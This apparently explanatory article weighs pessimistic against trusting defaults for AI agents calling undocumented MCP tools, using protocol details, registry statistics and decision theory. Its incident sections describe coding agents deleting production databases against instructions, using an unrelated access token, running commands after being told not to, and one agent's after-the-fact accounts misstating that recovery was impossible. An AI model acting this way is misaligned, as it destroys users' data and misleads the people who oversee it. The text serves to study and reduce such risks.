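# Should AI agents treat undocumented tools as dangerous by default?

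## What does an agent know about a tool before it calls it?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works on a task by taking actions as well as writing replies. It acts through tools, which are functions the model can call to read or change something outside the conversation, such as a calendar, a database or a folder of files. Some tools only look things up, while others delete records, send messages or spend money, and an agent often has to decide whether to call a tool before it can be sure which kind it is. It can follow a pessimistic default and treat a tool with unknown effects as destructive until something shows otherwise, or follow a trusting default, which lets it call the tool unless something shows it to be dangerous. The choice matters only when the agent doesn't know what a tool does, so it helps to know how much it can find out before the call.

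A model calls tools only through a host, the application that runs it, such as a coding assistant or a desktop chat program. The host forwards the model's calls and can ask the user for approval first. The tools come from servers, programs that may run on the user's own machine or somebody else's. Most of the measurements so far concern servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, proposed in 2024 so that any server could offer tools to any host. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put monthly downloads of the protocol's developer kits above 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year. Downloads are only a loose guide to use, but the standard is clearly widely used.

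### From the request to the effect

Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up the old files in a project folder, and the host is connected to a server with a tool named `tidy_folder`. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) page, part of the current specification, describes the messages that the host and server exchange. The host first sends a `tools/list` request. The server returns an entry for each tool, with a name, usually a plain-language description, and an input schema, which formally lists the arguments the tool accepts (here, perhaps, a folder and an age in days). The host adds these entries to the model's context, the text the model works from, alongside the user's request. The model picks `tidy_folder` and writes a call that specifies the folder "reports" and files older than 90 days. The host can then ask the user to confirm the call or proceed without asking. If the call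 goes ahead, the host sends the server a `tools/call` message, the server runs its code, and the model receives a line of text, perhaps "42 files tidied".

The server's code determines whether those 42 files were archived or permanently deleted, and the model has not seen that code. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* that the model receives a tool's metadata but cannot see its implementation. In one real case they give, a tool named `webpage-to-markdown` was accurately described as "Convert a webpage to markdown", but its code checked only that the web address was not empty. The description did not reveal that an attacker who manipulated the agent could make the tool fetch private pages on the server's own side.

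The agent's knowledge can also go out of date. A server may change its list of tools, and the specification only recommends that the server notify hosts that have subscribed to such changes.

### Belief, action and enforcement

Discussions of unknown tools use the word "default" for what the model believes about a tool, what it does based on that belief, and what the host enforces regardless of that belief. The model's belief does not always determine the other two. A model may predict that `tidy_folder` permanently deletes files and still call it, because the user asked for a clean-up or because the agent is working on a spare copy of the folder. Another model may believe the tool is harmless, but the host may still hold the call because it requires confirmation before running anything without a read-only label. Training and instructions shape the model's beliefs and actions, but either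 can still be wrong. The host's rule is ordinary software and applies every time, though it can still rely on a wrong label.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) treats tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model may find and call them on its own judgement. Its tools page recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call. The specification's overview goes further and says that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". This wording does not formally prohibit trusting tools by default, because the same document gives binding force only to key words in capitals, and this "must" is in lower case. According to the overview, the protocol also cannot enforce its safety principles, so a host that never asks for consent can still exchange valid messages with a server.

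*When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), a study of destructive tools in public code repositories, reports that about nine in ten have no server-side confirmation step. A confirmation prompt could therefore usually come only from the host, and hosts differ in how they handle unlabeled tools.

### The four safety labels

Since its revision of 26 March 2025, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has let a server attach optional safety labels, called annotations, to each tool. Four of them describe the tool's behaviour, and the MCP schema, which formally defines the message fields, gives each of these four a default value for the host to assume if the server omits it.

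| Label | Meaning when true | Value if missing | What a host must then assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false | The tool may change things |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive updates; if false, it only adds | true | The changes may destroy something |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false | A second try may do the thing twice |
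| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with an open world of outside entities | true | The tool may reach outside systems |

The labels `destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` are meaningful only when `readOnlyHint` is false, since a tool that changes nothing cannot destroy anything. If a tool has no labels, a host that follows the schema treats `readOnlyHint` as false and assumes the tool may modify its environment. `destructiveHint` then applies and defaults to true, so the host assumes the changes may be destructive. The host must also assume that retrying after a timeout is unsafe and that the tool may interact with outside parties. An unlabelled tool therefore gets the worst value for all four labels, so the default is fully pessimistic, at least in what the host believes about the tool.

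The specification's tools page includes the examples `get_weather`, which looks up the weather for a city, and `execute_sql`, which runs database commands. Neither has safety labels. A host that relied only on labels would have to treat both as possibly destructive, even though their descriptions make clear that the weather lookup is almost certainly safe and the database tool could be dangerous.

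If a tool only reads, its developer can mark it as non-destructive by setting `readOnlyHint: true`. If it only adds records, the developer has to set `destructiveHint: false` explicitly, because the default is true. Setting only `openWorldHint: false` leaves the tool classed as possibly destructive. These labels help only if the host believes them, and under the specification hosts should distrust labels unless they come from a trusted server.

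Even if a tool's labels are complete and honest, a host can't learn from any of MCP's four labels whether or how it can undo an effect, as Trofimov and Novikov (2026) point out in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*. They describe an agent with a budget of 1,500 euros that books a flight for 900 and a hotel for 700 at the same time. Both calls succeed, but the total is over budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. A booking arguably only adds something, so the server's developer could label it non-destructive in good faith, even though the agent can't recover the money. MCP's definition of "destructive" is therefore narrower than "irreversible", and a cautious default exists to prevent irreversible mistakes.

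Labels also describe tools one at a time, so they can't show risks that come from combining tools. In a March 2026 blog post, the Model Context Protocol maintainers give the example of `search_emails`, which is neither safe nor dangerous by itself. If the same session also contains a tool that brings in text from strangers and a tool that can send data out, an attacker's hidden instruction could make the agent read private mail and pass it on.

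### How many tools have descriptions and labels

A tool may have no description, a vague one such as "Tidies a folder", or a clear one but no safety labels. For the purpose of choosing a default, a tool is undocumented if the agent cannot establish its effects from the description and labels together. Nobody has counted such tools directly. Researchers have counted missing labels, but these are only a rough proxy, because `get_weather` has no labels and can be understood without them, and a tool with all four labels may still have a very poor description.

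Tools with no description are rare. MCP makes the description optional, but Shi and colleagues found that all 1,856 tools in their sample had one, though one description was empty or uninformative. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, found descriptions for 2,759 of 2,766 tools.

Thin descriptions are common. When Shi and colleagues graded the tool descriptions in their sample by content, about 65% gave only the tool's basic function, in little more than one sentence on average. Another 28% added operating constraints, such as what input the tool requires. Only 7%, or 130 tools, included security restrictions, advice against misuse or limits on access. A tool's effects can be clear without these details, so the 7% figure doesn't measure how many tools have clear effects. "Deletes a file" would fall in the lowest useful grade but still tell an agent what it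 most needs to know. The grading does show that when a short description is ambiguous, an agent usually has little other text to go on.

The share of tools without annotations varies widely between studies. Only 325 of the 1,856 tools in Shi and colleagues' sample had any annotations, so 82% had none. Afsar found that 59% had none, and Trofimov and Novikov, who counted the most tools, found 26%.

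| Count | How the sample was drawn | Tools | Without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 100 servers from GitHub, ranked by stars and screened by hand | 1,856 | 82% |
| Afsar | Random draw of 400 locally run servers from the official registry; 195 started | 2,766 | 59% |
| Trofimov and Novikov | All reachable remote servers in the official registry | 98,291 | 26% |
| The same, without the largest publisher | As above | 54,064 | 47% |

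Much of the gap comes from a single publisher. It supplied 45% of the tools Trofimov and Novikov counted, and each had all four labels, apparently from a template. Without that publisher, the unlabelled share rises to 47%, which is not far from Afsar's figure. The two counts also cover different parts of the registry. Afsar launched each package once on a local machine, without repairs or passwords, while Trofimov and Novikov queried servers that other people were already running online.

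Shi and colleagues' much higher figure is harder to explain. Popularity ought to lower the share of unlabelled tools. Afsar ran the same test on 24 well-known servers picked by hand and found only 41.5% of tools unlabelled, because the reference servers that fill such lists tend to have labels. Timing may explain part of the difference, since Shi and colleagues searched for vulnerability reports in February 2026 and the other two counts date from July and August. A few large servers may also have skewed the result. In Afsar's sample, every server that had tools labelled either all of them (72 servers) or none (122), so a few large servers can change the percentage of unlabelled tools considerably, and a sample of 100 servers is small enough for that to matter. Both explanations are guesses. For a server that a user picks from the registry, expecting about half the tools to be unlabelled is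 more sensible than expecting either extreme, though the user will probably find that some servers label every tool and others label none.

The presence of a label is also weaker evidence than it seems. Trofimov and Novikov found `destructiveHint` set on 66% of tools, but mostly on tools also marked read-only, where it has no meaning. Only 13% of tools had a `destructiveHint` that applied, and just 3% were declared destructive. Excluding the big publisher barely changes these two figures. A host that asked the user only about tools declared destructive would therefore seldom ask, while one that treated every missing label as a warning would ask about a large part of the registry.

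### Three positions on what to do

One option is for the agent to ask the user before calling the tool. The MCP specification takes this position on paper. It calls for consent before every tool call and sets pessimistic defaults for missing labels. Asking helps because the user often knows things that the tool's entry leaves out, such as that the "reports" folder has no backup. However, it only works if the user reads and understands the prompt.

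Many agent developers prefer to trust a tool and limit the damage it can do. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers describe two camps among users. Developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing, which means running a tool in a closed environment that limits what it can harm, while enterprise adopters want more labels than MCP has. But sandboxing does not require trusting the tool. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026), a study of servers whose code departs from their descriptions, advises hosts not to trust metadata by default and to isolate any tool whose behaviour is uncertain. If `tidy_folder` runs on a copy of the folder, any damage it does there is easy to undo. A sandbox helps much less with a tool whose purpose is to send an email or make a payment.

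The maintainers lean towards varying the default with the evidence, which they call graduated trust. A company that runs its own servers behind a login can use labels to decide which calls need approval, whereas labels on a server that somebody found on the internet are "informational at best". The richer labels that the enterprise camp wants would supply the evidence needed for more detailed rules. The maintainers still want safety guarantees to rest on controls such as sandboxes and network restrictions, which work even when a label is false. They also admit that graduated trust is more of a design opportunity than a common feature, since most hosts treat any server the user has installed as trusted and draw no further distinctions.

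## When is it worth stopping to ask?

If the default is to vary with the evidence, as the MCP maintainers suggest, a host needs a way to decide when a confirmation prompt, a request that a person approve a call before it runs, is worth the interruption. The simplest way is to compare average costs. Let p be the chance that a call does unwanted damage and L the loss if it does. An agent that goes ahead without asking can expect to lose p × L. If it asks, the person spends time and attention on the prompt whether or not anything is wrong, and c is the cost of that. The person also won't stop every harmful call. Let q be the catch rate, the share of harmful calls that a reviewer stops when asked. Some damage still gets through, with probability p × (1 − q), so asking costs c + p × (1 − q) × L on average. That is less than p × L when

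p × q × L > c

The left side is the average damage that one prompt prevents, and the right side is what the prompt costs.

In this rule, p is the doubt that remains after the agent reads the tool's description and any safety labels. For `get_weather`, p is close to zero even without labels. The rule is hard to apply only when a tool is truly undocumented.

### An example in dollars

Suppose an agent knows only that 21% of tools can destroy something and that 0.2% of calls to such tools do unwanted damage. Then p is 0.21 × 0.002 = 0.00042, or about one call in 2,400. Suppose also that the damage costs $5,000 and that answering a prompt takes about a minute, which costs $1 for someone who earns $60 an hour. The 21% is measured, but the 0.2%, the $5,000 and the $1 are invented for illustration.

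A reviewer who catches every harmful call saves $2.10 per prompt, so asking is worth the $1 it costs. At a catch rate of 13.6%, which is also a measured figure, the reviewer saves only $0.29 per prompt, and the agent should proceed without asking. Over 10,000 calls, the prompts would cost $10,000, and the weaker reviewer would prevent about $2,900 of the $21,000 in expected damage. Asking breaks even at a catch rate of 48%.

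| What the agent knows about the tool | Saving per prompt, q = 100% | Saving per prompt, q = 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (p = 0.00042) | $2.10 | $0.29 |
| It can destroy something (p = 0.002) | $10.00 | $1.36 |
| It cannot destroy anything (p = 0) | $0 | $0 |

The middle row shows the value of a good description. Once the agent knows that a tool can destroy something, a $1 prompt is worth its cost even with the weak reviewer. With an undocumented tool, the agent has to use an average over harmless and dangerous tools, which may be too low to justify a prompt even when the tool is dangerous. Knowing who made the tool can also raise or lower p.

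The result depends heavily on the invented figure of 0.2% for the share of calls to destructive tools that do unwanted damage. If the share were 2%, the weak reviewer would save $2.86 per prompt on a completely unknown tool, and asking would again be worthwhile.

### Going ahead, asking or leaving the tool alone

Comparing actions and questions by their expected value is an old idea in software design. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied it to LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's email and offered to open the calendar or draft an appointment. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this help, then acted, asked or did nothing. Each choice had one value if the user wanted help and another if not, and acting had a lower value when the help was unwanted. The expected value of a choice was the average of its two values,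 weighted by their probabilities. Each expected value is a straight line when plotted against the probability that the user wants help, and the best choice changes where the lines cross. LookOut therefore needed only two thresholds, doing nothing below the lower one, asking between them and acting above the upper one.

Horvitz's method for handling uncertainty about what the user wants also works for uncertainty about what a tool does. It brings back the option of not using the tool, which the simple rule leaves out. Suppose a successful call is worth $20 to the user (another invented figure) and the other numbers stay as before. With a perfect reviewer, the agent should go ahead if p is below 0.02%, ask if p is between 0.02% and 95%, and leave the tool alone above that. With a catch rate of 13.6%, asking is the best choice only between about 0.15% and 0.44%. Above 0.44%, the agent should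 leave the tool alone, because a reviewer who misses about six in seven harmful calls offers too little protection. With a weak reviewer, the agent should therefore use more low-risk tools without asking and avoid more of the risky ones.

Reviewers also mistakenly stop harmless calls that the user had authorised. If a reviewer wrongly refused one harmless call in 50, each prompt would cost a further $0.40 in lost work. The value of c also changes during the day. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, and an ill-timed question does similar harm.

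### How one prompt weakens the next

The calculation so far treats q as fixed, but a reviewer who sees many prompts may stop reading them carefully, an effect known as confirmation fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that asks a person to review five actions a day with one that asks about five hundred. The second leads to a worse outcome despite more oversight, because routine prompts use up the attention needed for the dangerous action. The paper's main claim is that a guard is safest when it doesn't ask about every action.

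There is some evidence for the decline in attention, but it comes from code review rather than prompts about tools. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people who reviewed code from AI agents came to approve more of it while writing 28% fewer inline comments. Comments fell as approvals rose (a correlation of −0.556), which fits habit better than justified trust, since reviewers who had correctly learned that the code was good could approve more of it and still look as closely. The evidence for a falling q is indirect, because reviewers who comment less don't necessarily miss more mistakes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reports that users who tire of frequent, uninformative prompts switch to allowing everything, which is the extreme case where q drops to zero.

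Fatigue adds a term to the asking rule. Suppose each prompt lowers the catch rate on every later prompt by a small amount d. Asking now is then worthwhile only if

p × q × L > c + d × (the sum of p × L over all later prompts)

The new term is the extra damage that the reviewer will let through later because of this prompt.

In another invented example, an agent spends a day making 100 calls to unknown tools like the one in the first example, followed by ten calls that each have a 1% chance of doing $5,000 of damage. The reviewer catches everything at first, but each prompt lowers the catch rate by half a percentage point. If the host asks about all 110 calls, the catch rate falls to 50% by the first risky call, and the prompts prevent $397 of expected damage. If the host asks only about the ten risky calls, the prompts prevent $489. Asking less is safer in this case, and it also saves $100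 of attention.

Each early prompt prevents at most $2.10 of damage but leads to an extra $2.50 of damage later, because the reviewer is less alert by then. A prompt about `get_weather` would do the same harm and prevent almost nothing, and a host that asked about every unlabelled tool would produce many such prompts. The later damage depends on which risky calls are still to come and how quickly the reviewer's attention recovers. A prompt after the last risky call of the day costs only the dollar for the prompt itself, and even early prompts do little harm if attention recovers quickly.

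### Several agents and one person

Each prompt also takes up time that the person could spend answering another agent. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) built a mathematical model of agents that direct their questions to the same person. Each agent lacks a piece of information it needs, such as the longest delivery time a manager will accept for a purchase. In each period, it can search old records for the answer, do other work on the task, or wait. It can also ask the person at any point, but the person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The model penalizes delay, searches, interruptions and answers.

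In one example, an agent has nothing left to do except find the missing information. There is a 60% chance that the records contain it, and if they do, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. The person is available half the time. A period of delay costs 1 and a search costs 0.1. The best time to ask then depends on the fee for interrupting the person:

| Fee for interrupting | When the agent should ask |
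|---|---|
| 1.5 or less | At once |
| 3 | After 1 failed search |
| 8 | After 3 failed searches |
| 60 | After 6 failed searches |

Even when the fee for asking is 60, equal to 60 periods of delay, the agent eventually stops searching and asks. Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer, so the chance of success falls from 30% on the first search to about 8% on the fourth.

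The missing information in this model is something like a preference, rather than what a tool does. But an agent facing an undocumented tool can often search as well as ask, using the server's documentation, its source code or the logs of earlier calls. The thresholds suggest that it should do some searching before it interrupts anyone, and more when the person is busy.

Wang and colleagues also calculate the loss that one agent's question causes another agent. If two agents can do nothing until the person answers, the less urgent one should wait, and the loss is what its task loses per period times the extra wait. If the person is available half the time and the tasks lose 4 and 1 per period, that loss is 2. With more agents, the right order can depend on all of them. In one case, an urgent task should go first when only one other task is waiting, but second when a third joins the queue,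 because the urgent agent will probably find its own answer in the records. That leaves the person free for the new agent, whose answer isn't there. An agent therefore can't decide how important its question is from its own task alone. A policy that used these pairwise losses came within 0.07% of the lowest possible total loss, on average, in 864 synthetic cases, and lost 18 to 31% less than three standard rules for when to ask.

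An agent that still has useful work to do may be right to ask sooner, because the person can answer while it works. In one example, adding one unit of work raised the chance that the person had to answer from 50% to 75%, and asking early was still the best policy, so asking rarely isn't always the mark of a good agent.

In the model, the person always answers correctly, however many questions arrive. Because it leaves out fatigue, its penalties for asking cover only delay, and the loss of attention in the previous example would add to them.

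### Worst-case reasoning

A 1-in-2,400 chance of losing $5,000 and a 1-in-10-million chance of losing $21 million have about the same expected loss, $2.10, but somebody who could never recover from losing $21 million might reasonably consider the second risk worse. The agent's estimate of how likely an unfamiliar tool is to cause a loss may also be little more than a guess.

The most cautious alternative is to ignore probabilities and judge every action by its worst possible result. This rule forbids nearly every tool call, because the agent can't see the server's code. For all it knows, `get_weather` deletes the reports folder, and so does any tool it might use to check. Doing nothing isn't safe either, because it's always possible that the delay will ruin the user. When every option has a terrible worst case, the rule gives the agent no way to choose between them.

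Cohen and Hutter (2020) propose a milder version in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their idealised agent learns from rewards and holds many world-models, which are complete hypotheses about how its environment responds to its actions. It assigns each a probability, keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold, β, and ignores the rest. For each plan, it finds the lowest expected reward under any of the remaining world-models, then follows the plan for which that value is highest. The agent also has a mentor, a person or a policy known to be safe, who can choose an action for it. It tends to defer to the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better, and always defers when the lowest expected reward is zero for every plan.

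With β close enough to 1, this agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, even one its designers never thought of. The proof uses a world-model that matches reality until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever after. Since the event has never happened, the agent cannot have seen any evidence against this world-model. If the world-model stays among those the agent considers, any plan that would cause the event scores zero, and the agent picks something else or defers to the mentor. The chance that this protection ever fails is at most (1 − β) divided by the probability that the agent initially gave to that world-model.

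Whether the agent calls an unfamiliar tool depends almost entirely on β. Suppose the agent has two world-models, one in which the call is harmless and one, with probability 0.00042, in which it is ruinous. At a β of 95%, the agent ignores the second model and makes the call. At 99.99%, it includes the second model and refuses, however useful the tool would be. A small change in β can therefore switch the agent directly from trusting unfamiliar tools by default to refusing them. Cohen and Hutter themselves mention 2003 experiments by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

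The guarantee holds only if the true environment is among the agent's world-models, and the calculations are impractical except in very simple settings. The agent asks its mentor less and less often, but the proof puts no limit on how long this takes. The mentor also chooses the action, whereas a person answering a confirmation prompt only approves or rejects what the agent has proposed. Cohen and Hutter warn that people who would never choose a disastrous series of actions may still fail to recognise one when they watch another agent carry it out. Their result therefore has little bearing on a host whose reviewer has a low catch rate.

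### Capping the chance of a severe loss

A host can also keep using expected value for ordinary decisions and add a limit for serious ones. In *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of agents that offer help without being told to, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) allow an action only if the user has authorised it and the chance that its loss exceeds a level H is at most a small number ε. The agent then picks the most valuable action that meets both conditions.

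Suppose an operator sets H at $1,000 and ε at 1 in 10,000. The unknown tool in the first example has about a 4-in-10,000 chance of causing a $5,000 loss, so the agent isn't allowed to call it, however valuable the call would be. If ε were 1 in 1,000, the call would be allowed. The cap protects against rare disasters whose risk a large enough benefit could justify under an expected-value rule, but somebody has to choose both numbers, and the agent's probability estimates have to be accurate. The cap also treats a $5,000 loss the same as a $5 million loss, because both exceed H. And because it applies to each call separately, the risk builds up over many calls. An agent that made 10,000 independent calls, each at the 1-in-10,000 limit, would have a 63% chance of at least one severe loss.

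In this framework, an agent that does not know whether it has permission to make a call may not make it, but it may ask for permission. Tang and colleagues add that a question has no value as information if no answer could change the agent's beliefs, its permissions or what it does next. A prompt that the user approves every time without reading has almost no value as information, although it still formally grants permission.

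### The value of waiting before an irreversible step

Mistakes are worse when nobody can undo them, and economists have worked out what it is worth to delay an irreversible decision. The idea goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a government that could clear a forest for farming. The government can't reverse the decision once it clears the forest, but if it waits, it may learn how valuable the forest is and can still clear it later. Economists call the value of that chance to learn quasi-option value.

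An agent that is about to delete old reports faces a similar choice. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody still needs them, in which case deleting them costs $200. Otherwise, deleting them is worth $30 today or $25 tomorrow. (The numbers are again invented.) Deleting them now is worth $7 on average, which is better than keeping them for ever. But if the user will know by tomorrow whether anybody needs the reports, waiting is worth $22.50 on average. The quasi-option value is the difference, $15.50.

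This argument is still an expected-value calculation, with waiting added as a third choice, so it doesn't require a special dislike of risk. It does require that the agent will learn something while it waits. The OECD notes that delay gains nothing if the uncertainty can't be resolved. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whether or not anybody developed the land. That assumption often fails for tools. An agent that leaves `tidy_folder` alone for a day learns nothing about it unless somebody answers a question or reads the code. Sometimes the only way to find out what a tool does is to run it, which favours a trial on a copy of the folder over waiting.

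It is also hard to say which steps count as irreversible. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs only one way. If an agent took this literally, it would have to pause before every call, since even a harmless lookup takes a few seconds that can't be recovered. A workable rule has to depend on how difficult or expensive it would be to put things right. By that test, an agent should pause before booking a non-refundable flight, however the tool is labeled.

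Waiting can also do permanent damage. The OECD makes this point about climate policy, where money spent too early can't be recovered and warming that occurs during a delay can no longer be prevented. An agent that has found a fault in a running payment system may have an unfamiliar tool that would stop the payments. If it waits until morning for approval, the money paid out overnight may be as hard to recover as anything the tool could destroy.

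## How much harm would a pessimistic default prevent?

The examples of the asking rule used mostly invented damage figures. Real incidents show what goes wrong in practice. They also show that the pessimistic default helps only if the agent doesn't know what its call will do. In two well-documented cases where an agent destroyed a company's data, not knowing what the call would do was at most part of the problem.

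### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. He claimed that the agent deleted a database after he had told it not to change any code without permission (The Register, *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database*, 2025). SFist (2025) reported that it was the live production database and that Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all code changes. Nolan's *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (2025) also mentions the freeze and includes a response from Replit's chief executive.

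The agent lacked permission to delete the database, and nothing in these reports suggests that it was unsure what a deletion does. Lemkin's instructions were already stricter than a pessimistic default, because the agent was supposed to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", whatever tool it used. It went ahead anyway, so also telling it to treat unknown tools as dangerous would probably not have helped. A host that held the command until Lemkin approved it might have prevented the deletion, but only if it also held commands with well-known effects.

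The agent's explanation is poor evidence of what it knew. It wrote afterwards that it had "panicked", and it also told Lemkin that recovery was impossible. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation describes a rollback feature that covers database changes. If the agent was wrong about recovery, its account of why it acted also deserves little trust.

The PocketOS case comes closer to an unknown effect. PocketOS makes booking and customer-record software for car-rental firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes how an agent in the code editor Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database in April 2026. The agent was working in staging, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a mismatch between login credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume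 at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway a `volumeDelete` request. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but Railway accepted it for deletions too. The database and the backups on the same volume were gone within nine seconds.

Railway later recovered the data, as Abdelwahab reports in an article for the company, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and Tom's Hardware confirms. Abdelwahab explains that the request was so dangerous because customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made from Railway's dashboard, but a deletion made through the API, the interface that other programs use, took effect at once. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

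The name `volumeDelete` made clear that the request would destroy something, but the agent apparently misjudged how far the deletion would reach. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not read Railway's documentation. This is another after-the-fact account, but it fits the task the agent was working on. An agent that assumed the worst about anything it hadn't checked would have treated the volume as possibly shared with production and stopped to ask.

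A host's rule about unlabelled MCP tools would not have helped PocketOS, though, because the agent sent its request from the command line. A command line is a single tool that can do almost anything, so no label on it can show whether the next command is safe, and hosts need a separate rule for it. The *Manage approvals and permissions* page for Microsoft's code editor VS Code, for example, lists one setting for tools that need confirmation and another for terminal commands that may run without it.

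A host's enforcement can also fail. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the message, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team blamed a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to restrict the agent to reading until the user approves a plan.

### How often agents exceed their permission

These cases became known because they went badly, so they can't show how common such mistakes are. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured something close to that frequency with AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks that test for overreach, meaning actions by the agent beyond what the user asked for or allowed. The researchers turned 44 real cases of overreach into tasks, then made further versions with different settings, stakes and pressures. In one task, a user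 asks the agent to find the cause of a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The agent completes the task by finding the right fix, but it overreaches by posting the user's sensitive code in a forum reply.

The researchers ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three agent frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents overreached in 19.2% of them. The rate was 10.5% for the best of the 24 combinations and 26.6% for the worst. More reasoning made almost no difference on average (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high). In a smaller test, the researchers ran 30 of the tasks three times with each combination. The agent overreached at least once in 24.3% of these sets of three, so a task that goes well once may not go well again.

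These rates don't describe everyday work, because the researchers built the tasks around known failures, and 118 of the 286 tasks contain malicious text meant to mislead the agent. About 37% of the overreach caused no direct damage to safety or privacy, such as when an agent reacted to a user's own code submission without permission. But the researchers counted only the forbidden actions they had listed for each task, so they may have missed other overreach.

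Unknown tool effects play only a small part in the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues sort the pressures on the agent into 14 kinds, and only one resembles an undocumented tool. In this "changed technical environment", a system no longer behaves as its documentation describes. Most of the others concern what the user wanted or allowed, such as a vague instruction, an expired permission or a forged approval. An agent could know what every tool does and still fail these tasks, so the 19.2% mostly measures misjudged permission. A pessimistic default that covered only unknown tools would leave most of that 19.2% in place.

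Agents did overreach less often when they consulted the user before finishing, in 14.0% of runs compared with 21.6% of the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, framework, effort and type of task. This doesn't prove that asking caused the difference, since the same caution may lead an agent both to ask and to hold back. The simulated user was also an ideal reviewer that refused every forbidden action the agent proposed and wasn't subject to fatigue.

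The timing of the questions may matter more than their number. In 313 runs, the agent both overreached and asked the user something, and in 214 of these it asked only after it had overreached. A confirmation prompt from the host has an advantage because it always comes before the tool call.

### What servers do before a destructive call

How much harm extra prompts could prevent depends on how often a person already sees destructive calls. *When Neither Side Confirms*, the study of tools in public repositories, measured this by reading source code. Its evidence is about missing labels and missing approval steps, and many of the tools it covers have clear descriptions.

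MCP lets a server send the user a question through the host, separately from the host's own prompts. This feature, called elicitation, works only if the host relays the question. One database server in the registry asks the user to confirm before it drops a database, but if the host can't relay the question, the server drops the database without confirmation. Several popular hosts neither relay such questions nor prompt on their own, so their users would see no warning.

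*When Neither Side Confirms* counts a tool as destructive if some call to it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. This definition is broader than MCP's and closer to what a user would worry about. The researchers sampled 1,000 of the 17,554 eligible code repositories in the official MCP registry, taking the 200 most popular and 800 at random. A program searched the code and flagged 1,995 tools as possibly destructive. The researchers set aside 100 they had used to develop the program and sampled 366 of the remaining 1,895. Two language models from different companies separately read each tool's code, and a third model settled their disagreements. The models classified 269 tools as destructive, and the researchers weighted these to represent the registry.

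The search program had missed most of the destructive tools, so the researchers corrected their estimates with an audit of 40 repositories in which the two models listed every tool:

| What the server does by default | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and the tool has no destructive label | 70% |
| Labels the tool destructive but never asks | 20% |
| Requires a confirmation that the model itself can supply | 8.9% |
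| Asks the user, but goes ahead if the host can't relay the question | 0.2% |
| Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

Together, the top two rows give an estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation, with a 95% confidence interval of 82 to 95%. The split between the two rows is much less certain, since the interval for the 70% runs from 43 to 88%. The tools in the third row have little protection either. A server may refuse to delete anything until the call includes `confirm=true`, but the model writes the call and can add that parameter itself.

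The 21% in the earlier dollar example comes from the same audit, which found that 319 of the 1,519 tools in the 40 repositories were destructive. This base rate is unweighted, although ten of the 40 repositories came from the 200 most popular, which make up only about 1% of the eligible ones. A few servers with many tools could also change the figure considerably. The rate may be slightly too high. Two people checked 60 of the models' labels, and whenever they disagreed with the models about destructiveness, the models had labelled as destructive an action that the people considered reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. The researchers estimate that correcting for this would remove about 12% of destructive tools, which would lower the base rate to roughly 18%.

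Even 18% is far above the 3% of tools that Trofimov and Novikov found declared destructive in the registry's remote servers, but the two figures are compatible. The table suggests that about a fifth of destructive tools carry a destructive label and nothing else, which would be around 4% of all tools. The rest of the gap is largely destructive tools that their developers never labelled destructive.

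The audit also gives a rough idea of how many destructive tools are hard to recognise. The search program had found 188 of the 319 in the code. It looked for obvious signs of danger, such as a verb like "delete" or "send" in the name, a destructive label, a description that says the action is permanent, or a confirmation step in the code. Only 54 of the 188 had any of these signs. The other 71% include the truly undocumented tools. That figure is an upper limit on the share of the 188 whose danger an agent would overlook, and probably a very loose one, because a language model that reads the full description would certainly recognise more.

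### How hosts treat unlabelled tools

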